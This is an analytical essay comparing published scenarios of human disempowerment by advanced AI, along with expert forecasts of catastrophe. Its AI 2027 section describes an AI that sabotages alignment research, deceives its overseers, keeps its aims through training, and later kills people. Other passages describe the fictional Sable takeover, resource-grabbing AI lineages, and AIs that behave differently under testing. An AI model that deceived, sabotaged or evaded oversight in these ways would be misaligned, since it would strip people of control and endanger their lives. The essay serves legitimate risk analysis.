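A simple example shows how relative economic disempowerment could become absolute. Suppose that people's total income doubles every five years, while spending by AI systems starts at 1% of that income and doubles every year. Both spend the same fraction of their money on land, which is fixed in supply and goes to the highest bidder.

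| Year | People's income | AI spending | Share of land that people can afford |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 5 | 2 | 0.3 | 86% |
| 10 | 4 | 10 | 28% |
| 15 | 8 | 328 | 2% |

People's income never falls. In year 10 they can buy four times as many clothes and machines as at the start, but only about a quarter as much land. By year 15 their income is higher still, but they can't afford enough farmland to feed themselves. For most of the first decade, anyone looking at incomes would think the transition was going very well. The food shortage could be avoided if AI wants much less land per dollar than people do, or if a government reserves farmland for food.

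Whether a government would do this depends on whether it still needs its people. Governments have historically needed their people's taxes and military service, and Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence encouraged them to expand schooling and political rights. As evidence, they cite states that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less accountable to their citizens. Binder similarly writes that full automation "could make every state a petrostate".

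Norway is a partial exception. It has remained a democracy despite its oil wealth, probably because it already had strong institutions when it found the oil. A country that arranged to share the proceeds of AI fairly before its workers lost their bargaining power might do equally well. But Norway still needs people to run the country, extract the oil and serve as soldiers. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) treats the collapse of democratic institutions under a highly concentrated AI economy as a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome.

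If the state taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people could afford food, but they would depend entirely on a state that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because solving one problem makes another worse. They find the same difficulty when governments try to protect culture from AI, since a state with power over what people read and watch is harder for voters to control.

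The argument about culture is harder to test. Its example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users wrote about Sydney so much that it entered the training data of later models, and models from other companies now imitate it after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it shows that a pattern can spread partly because machines reproduce it easily. An ideology that spread this way could survive even if it ruined the people who believed it.

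Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate how likely this is or how long it would take. They note that labour has received about 60% of American output for over a century, so on this measure the process had hardly begun when they wrote. Their case is strongest on why people would lose influence, and weaker on why they would then go without food, because a society that produces a thousand times as much could feed everyone with a tiny part of its output even if it cared very little about them. As with a dominant AI, the outcome would then depend on whether anyone with power at least slightly preferred to keep people alive.

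### Competition among minds that can copy themselves

The blogger Raemon doubts that such a preference would last. In *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, he grants a smooth takeoff, fairly kind AIs, good defences against any AI that tries to seize power, and an Earth that starts out as a protected zone. He still guesses that most biological humans would die or die out 10 to 80 years later, though he thinks 80 is very unrealistic. His guess also covers cases where people become digital minds with doubtful consent or have to give up their humanity to keep up.

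Digital minds are easy to copy and modify. If there are many of them and nobody has authority over them all, sooner or later one lineage will try to take as many resources as it can, and its copies will inherit that tendency. This does little harm while the solar system has plenty of unused matter and energy. Once those run out, such lineages have the most resources, and the land and sunlight set aside for people are among the few things left to take.

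It might not help much if grabby minds were rare at first. Suppose that one mind in a million is grabby and that its lineage doubles every year, while the others hold back and double every two years. The ratio of grabby minds to the others then doubles every two years. After 20 of these doublings, or about 40 years, the grabby minds equal all the others combined, and ten years later they outnumber them by about 32 to one.

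Raemon borrows much of this from the economist Robin Hanson, who calls the present a "dream time". For most of history, population grew until it used up any surplus, so most people lived close to subsistence. In recent centuries wealth has grown faster than population, so people could afford beautiful buildings and help for strangers. Minds that could multiply as fast as someone could make chips might use up the surplus again, and those that spent part of their income on protecting humans would fall behind.

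Raemon accepts that superintelligent minds could solve this problem by foreseeing it and agreeing to prevent it. But he thinks they would have to agree early, because a year's delay could give such fast minds hundreds or thousands of subjective years in which to change. Software can also make exact copies, so a kind AI could check that its descendants shared its values. That would stop its own lineage from drifting, but it would not restrain other AIs or their descendants.

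One commenter pointed out that if a region of space can be defended, humans who lose the competition would lose the rest of the universe but wouldn't go extinct, and might keep the Earth. Raemon expects that no defence could hold out in the long run against whoever had taken whole galaxies first. But the nearest star other than the Sun is more than four light years away, and our galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so rivals with a galaxy's resources can't be the reason people die within a few decades. For Raemon's dates to be right, the defences would have to fail against rivals inside the solar system.

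Other commenters worried more about the remedy, because a safeguard strong enough to stop every grabby mind forever would need enormous power. One reader preferred muddling through to risking an authoritarian future with no escape. Raemon agrees that this is what makes the problem hard. He also says he is not very confident in the argument and finds its optimistic starting assumptions unrealistic.

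### Whether property would protect people

People could do without wages if they owned enough and AIs respected their ownership. Guive Assadi, who works for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers, told the podcast AXRP that the way to secure that respect is to give AIs with lasting goals the right to earn wages, make contracts and own land and shares. He thinks they would then depend on the property system themselves and be reluctant to undermine it by robbing or killing humans. He also thinks companies would have more reason to align AIs if AIs could demand wages.

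Assadi uses Alaska as an analogy. He puts the value of all property there at about a trillion dollars, or roughly $3,000 for each person in the rest of the United States. The other 49 states could change the constitution and take it. He thinks they don't because everyone else would realise they might be next. As a warning, he cites war communism in Russia after 1917, when the Bolsheviks confiscated almost all land and factories. By his figures, industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%.

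Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, objected that Alaskans are much like other Americans, while humans who produce nothing would be very unlike the AIs that do all the work. He argued that the AIs could treat those who contribute differently from those who don't, and no contributor would feel threatened. Assadi replied that useful AIs will themselves become obsolete. If there were several generations of AI, the weakest would see what happened to humans and expect the same treatment once better models arrived, so they would want a rule that protects owners who no longer produce anything.

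The strength of this reply depends on how much the risk to the AIs would rise. Say that humans own a share h of all property and the AIs own the rest. If the AIs take everything, they run an additional risk d of losing it all later. Taking is worthwhile for them only if

1 − d > 1 − h, or d < h

If humans own 30% of everything, the AIs gain by taking it as long as their risk of losing everything is below 30%, but if humans own only 1%, that risk must be below 1%. Losing relative power could therefore make humans safer from robbery.

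History suggests, however, that d can be close to zero. The United States protected its settlers' property while its government took land from Native Americans, and few settlers worried that they would be next. After the Second World War, Japan forced landlords to sell most of their rented farmland to the tenants for almost nothing, and its economy later boomed. War communism was ruinous partly because it took property from people whose work the country needed, and taking it from people who live on rents can do far less damage. Assadi's argument therefore works only if AIs expect to end up living on rents themselves. Filan doubts that they would if developers could keep upgrading them, and Assadi answers that people might then also be able to upgrade themselves.

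Even perfectly secure property might not preserve people's influence. Britain's landed aristocracy entered the industrial revolution with most of the country's wealth and control of Parliament. Nobody confiscated its estates, but it lost its dominance because the new fortunes came from factories and railways, which mostly belonged to other people. Human investors could lose influence in the same way if the best opportunities were in firms that AIs had founded and only AIs understood. Shareholders also have limited control over managers, and would have even less over managers much cleverer than themselves.

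Even a small, steady transfer of ownership to AIs could leave humans with a minority of the wealth. Suppose that each time the economy doubles, a tenth of what humans would have owned goes to AIs that own themselves. After 20 doublings, humans own only 0.9²⁰, or 12%, of everything. But the economy is then about a million times as large, so they are still more than 100,000 times as rich as at the start. This is relative disempowerment without poverty, and it could be very pleasant for anyone who began with something to invest.

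The poorest half of humanity owns about 2% of the world's wealth, and most of these people live by their work. Secure property rights would not help them if their wages collapsed, and giving AIs the right to own property would add new bidders for the land they rent. Someone who owned the 2,000 square metres that feed him could refuse a solar company's offer, at least until a tax based on the land's new value forced him to sell. A tenant could not stop his landlord from accepting it. Assadi's proposal is a defence against AIs that steal and kill, and he doesn't claim that it would feed people who own nothing.

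### Resistance and reversal

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that people in these scenarios watch their own decline without fighting back. He accepts that AI could weaken human influence over the economy, culture and the state, but complains that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the loss worse. Workers who lose their jobs may strike, riot or vote for parties that promise to ban the machines, and any of these could slow or reverse the process.

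Jedlička's historical examples are the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers destroyed threshing machines. He admits that these revolts' direct effects were often short-lived. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death. He thinks today's workers may be better placed, because many of those at risk are highly skilled professionals who know how to organise. Hollywood's screenwriters, for example, went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI.

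Jedlička also expects countries to differ. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, and China's government keeps tight control of its economy, so either might limit the damage in ways the United States would not. Within a country, people whose incomes depend on AI could form a bloc of "AI-loyalists" against the people AI has displaced. Some people will become attached to AI companions, and others will resent being told what to do by a machine. He therefore expects the future to branch repeatedly and thinks a single smooth path to disempowerment is unlikely.

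The "social singularity" in Jedlička's title is a sudden change in society caused by expecting the technological singularity, and it could happen before the technology exists. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Similarly, a widespread belief that superintelligence is near could set off a revolt or a law that prevents anyone from building it. The AI executives who called for limits in 2026 were also reacting to something nobody had built, but Jedlička would count this as part of a social singularity only if the reaction became strong enough to change the course of development.

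Jedlička's criticism of Kulveit and colleagues is fair, but they expect AI to help states predict protests and stop them early, and machine police would not refuse to fire on a crowd. Binder adds that a ban on the robots would be hard to maintain, because any country that allowed them would be vastly richer within a few years. Jedlička himself acknowledges that an uprising might fail and strengthen the existing order, and that disempowerment could continue smoothly for a long time before anyone rebelled.

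Whether people keep their livelihood could depend on when they act, since strikes work only while employers need the strikers. After the Luddites lost, the new factories still needed workers, whose descendants used that leverage to win higher pay and the vote. In a transition to full automation, people would have the most power to change course while AI still depended on their manual labor. If Binder is right about the factory boom, work would be plentiful in those years, and many people would see little reason to object.

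## Where the published scenarios part ways

The best-known scenario of how superintelligence might arrive also depends on a choice that people make while they can still change course. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* with four co-authors in April 2025. The scenario splits into two endings, and in one of them everybody dies. *AI 2027* recommends neither ending, and its stated goal is "predictive accuracy".

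### The committee's decision

AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, an invented American company whose AI systems take over more and more of its research during 2027. By September it has Agent-4, which is far better at AI research than any person. The safety team then notices that copies of Agent-4 do better at some alignment work when researchers add random noise to their computations, as if the noise had disrupted deliberate sabotage. Tools for examining the copies' internal activity also detect a lot of thought about deceiving people. None of this proves that Agent-4 is misaligned, and a Chinese rival is only about two months behind.

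After someone leaks the team's concerns to the press, a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the two endings diverge at that decision.

In the race ending, the committee lets work with Agent-4 continue. OpenBrain trains Agent-4 until the warning signs disappear, but Agent-4's aims don't change, and it designs its successor to serve them. In the slowdown ending, the committee restricts Agent-4 and brings in outside researchers, who confirm that it is misaligned. OpenBrain shuts it down, returns to an older model and builds new ones that reason in readable English, so that researchers can spot bad aims early.

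But the endings differ in more than the decision. The slowdown works because researchers then solve the alignment problem within months. If that had taken them five years, a pause of a few months would probably have led to the same extinction slightly later. And if Agent-4 had been aligned, carrying on would not have killed anyone. Kokotajlo and colleagues show only two of the four combinations of decision and difficulty, so we can't tell from comparing the endings how much depends on each.

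A company also needs a big enough lead to pause without being overtaken. In the slowdown ending, the US government gives OpenBrain the chips of other American companies, which keeps it ahead of China. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explores a harder case, in which two American rivals enter 2027 only a month behind OpenBrain. If OpenBrain alone paused for two months, it would end up a month behind both.

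### What becomes of people

In the race ending, life improves for most people for about two years after the vote. AI takes their jobs, but many are glad to stop working because the economy is growing very fast and governments, advised by AI, are generous. An observer in 2029 might well call the transition painless.

Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* describes a scenario in which AIs kill everyone in mid-2030 to make room for more solar panels and data centres. The AIs don't use anyone's body as fuel. They keep some brain scans and engineer human-like creatures that sit in offices and approve of everything the AIs do.

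A shortage of land does not easily explain why the killings happen in mid-2030. Empty desert could hold enough solar farms for about four doublings of world energy use. To fill it between the start of 2028 and mid-2030, the AIs would have to double energy use every seven or eight months. In Binder's projection, even the first doubling of electricity generation takes about four years. A superintelligence might beat that projection, but otherwise it would still have plenty of desert in 2030, and the killings would make more sense as a way to remove an obstacle than as a way to get scarce land.

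In the slowdown ending, people survive and become rich, but the superintelligence is aligned with the committee, whose members could use it to rule everyone else for as long as they liked. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview on the Effective Altruism Forum, sum up the two endings as human extinction and "an irreversible concentration of power". The slowdown ending is much better for human survival, but it is still a serious loss for anyone who cares about self-government.

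In July 2026, Kokotajlo's team published its actual recommendation, "AI 2040: Plan A". In this plan, the United States and China agree to a slowdown that each can verify, and superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a decade of work on alignment and on spreading power widely. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo wants companies to be open about "everything but the model weights" (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that outsiders can check their work. The plan relies on cooperation between rival governments instead of the slowdown ending's two assumptions, a quick solution to alignment and a committee that behaves well.

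### How far reality has kept up

In 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, compared its forecasts for 2025 with what had happened. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* found that progress had been 58 to 66% as fast as the scenario predicted. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%, but the group considered that a worse measure.

In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, between 21 and 33 months after publication. At 0.65 times that pace, those figures become 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. The AI Futures Project also expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly than before, and allowing for this moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

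These corrections add more time before the takeoff than during it. Kokotajlo's own median estimate for the takeoff's length was about one year, and even two years would be less time than the EU took to pass its AI Act. The grading also covers only 2025, before most of the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic. In a separate update, the authors had moved their forecast for superintelligence later, to 2034, but by November 2026 they were moving their dates earlier.

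### A predicted ending and an invented path

Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) has only one ending. In the story in its middle chapters, a fictional company leaves an AI called Sable running overnight on difficult mathematics. Training has given Sable aims that nobody intended. It needs human workers until it has machines that can replace them, and then its industry grows until the Earth can no longer support life.

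Yudkowsky and Soares are far more confident about the ending than about the events leading up to it. Someone who drops an ice cube into hot water can predict that it will melt without predicting where each molecule will go, and they think extinction is predictable in the same way. They offer Sable's path as an illustration and don't expect real events to follow it.

So a flaw in the story does little to weaken the thesis. Suppose the story has ten steps, each with an even chance of happening once the previous one has. The whole story then has about a one in a thousand chance of coming true. But if there were 900 equally likely paths to extinction, and no two could happen together, the probability of extinction would still be about 88%. For the same reason, the story is hardly any evidence for the thesis, however plausible it seems. We know that ice melts because people have watched it happen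 and understand why, whereas the prediction about superintelligence depends on disputed premises about indifference and the difficulty of alignment.

Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk* magazine, criticised one of those premises in her review, *More Was Possible* (2025). She argued that the book's case relies on AI becoming overwhelmingly powerful very suddenly, and that Yudkowsky and Soares do too little to defend this. If AI improves in steps, developers can try their alignment methods on weaker systems, see how they fail and correct them before a failure would be fatal.

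Yudkowsky and Soares argue that however slowly AI improves, it will at some point become able to kill everyone. Until then, people can learn from failures. Safety methods can be tested only during that period, but they have to work on the first attempt afterwards, when there may be no chance to correct a failure. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test thoroughly on the ground but can't bring back for repairs after launch.

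A gradual takeoff would not remove this problem, but it could make it much smaller. Engineers who have launched a nearly identical probe know more about the next one than engineers who have only built aeroplanes. The comparison is least reassuring if the AI can tell when people are testing it, since it might then behave differently afterwards. In the race ending, for example, Agent-4's training removes the warning signs but leaves the danger. So the disagreement is partly about how well tests on weaker systems predict what stronger ones will do, and developers can gather evidence on that as they go.

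The book's reputation rose with the incidents of 2026. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of an article by the news agency, calls the book the most extreme form of the warning and says that people with such views had seemed to be losing the argument until the summer of 2026. The article concluded that nobody knows whether AI will kill everyone, but that it probably won't.

### The scenarios side by side

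The table applies the four questions about pace, harm, ownership and use to these scenarios and to the ones from earlier sections.

| Scenario | How fast does the change come? | Who suffers on the way? | Who holds the resources at the end? | What use do the holders make of humans? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altman's 2025 essay | Smoothly, with a takeoff already under way | Workers who lose their jobs, with new wealth to help them | People in general, if access to superintelligence is cheap and wide | None in particular; people find new things to do |
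| *AI as Normal Technology* | Over decades | Workers in changing occupations, as with earlier technologies | People, firms and governments, much as now | Work, more and more of it supervising AI |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Superintelligence within months of the vote | Workers, with generous support | A small committee, through an aligned AI | None; people live on what the AI economy provides |
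| *AI 2027*, race ending | Slightly faster | Hardly anyone until 2030, then everyone | Misaligned AIs | None; the AIs kill people who are in the way |
| Gradual disempowerment | Step by step, with no set date | People who live by their work, and possibly most others later | AI-run firms and states | Less and less, until people are a cost |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Quickly in the story, but the thesis sets no speed | Everyone | A misaligned AI | Labour at first, then matter and energy |

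Of these scenarios, the two endings of *AI 2027* are the most alike in speed, but people survive and are rich in one, while nobody survives in the other. *AI as Normal Technology* and gradual disempowerment both describe institutions adopting AI bit by bit. Narayanan and Kapoor expect those institutions to keep needing people, at least as supervisors, while Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to make people unnecessary. Altman's smooth curve is consistent with either account.

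Other scenarios reach similar endings at different speeds. If gradual disempowerment became absolute, people could starve after decades without any attack, because machines had outbid them for land. For them, this would differ from Sable's takeover mainly in giving them more warning, which could still save them if they used the time.

### What experts and forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly panel of AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions). Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's estimates of the chance of an AI-related catastrophe, from a survey between 19 May and 10 June. To count, a catastrophe had to kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

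Panellists gave one set of answers for slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and another for rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. They also answered questions about AI's benefits under both scenarios between 16 June and 7 July, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

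| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

The experts expect rapid progress to bring larger benefits and about five times the risk by the end of the century, but they don't expect it to make people much more satisfied with their lives. Average life satisfaction worldwide was 5.44 on a scale from 0 to 10 in 2025, and none of the panel's median forecasts was above 6.1.

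The panel's growth forecast is surprisingly low. If progress is rapid, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050, which would double output about every 14 years. Christiano's slow takeoff requires a doubling in four years. The panel was therefore imagining AI like that in *AI 2027*, but an economy closer to the one in *AI as Normal Technology*. The 10% figure may not describe a world in which machines build more machines every year.

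The panel may also be underestimating how fast AI will improve. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from 20 April to 11 May, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success. Before the survey closed, METR estimated that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos could already complete tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes. AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years will be somewhat or very positive, according to 57.5% of the experts, 69.8% of the superforecasters and 42.0% of the public.

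AI Impacts, which surveys researchers who publish on AI, found more worry. According to SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, the group released its latest results in September 2026 but had collected the answers in December 2024. The 1,489 researchers who answered the question about extinction or lasting, severe disempowerment gave a median probability of 10% and a mean of 18%. The median in the 2023 edition was 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes that edition's question, which asked about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

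Responses varied widely around the median. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* describes what appears to be the same survey and puts the 25th percentile at 1% and the 75th at 25%. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but almost half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. For an earlier question, reported in AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023), people divided 100% among five outcomes from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction as an example of the latter. The median share for "extremely bad" was 5%.

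Only about a tenth of the researchers AI Impacts contacted for its latest survey replied. If those who worry about extinction are more likely to reply, the results will overstate how worried the field is. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports, for example, that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part in 2023 after reading the questions because he thought they took the "existential-risk perspective".

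Narayanan and Kapoor raise a more basic objection in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. They write that these probabilities, unlike nearly all other numerical forecasts, do not come from a validated model or method. Narayanan's complaint is about extinction forecasts in particular, since he advises the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and thinks it valuable. It seems right that nobody should treat 2% and 10% as measurements, but the surveys are still good evidence that many people who know the technology don't regard the risk of catastrophe as negligible.

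All of these surveys closed before the attack on Hugging Face. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports a smaller survey of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews, from October 2026. Nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity overall, but more than four in ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% or more. Asked about the main danger over the next ten years, 37.9% chose malicious use by people, 28.2% chose structural effects such as concentrated power and economic upheaval, and fewer still chose misaligned AI.

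The surveys by the institute and AI Impacts did not cover how the holders of resources would use humans. They barely covered who the holders would be, although the institute's panel put a chance of roughly 25% on two more of the largest democracies becoming authoritarian by 2040 if progress is rapid. As a result, some scenarios in the table would count very differently in the two surveys. If AIs took permanent control and kept everyone comfortable, that would not count as a catastrophe under the institute's question, because nobody would have to die, but it could fall in the same category as extinction under AI Impacts' question.
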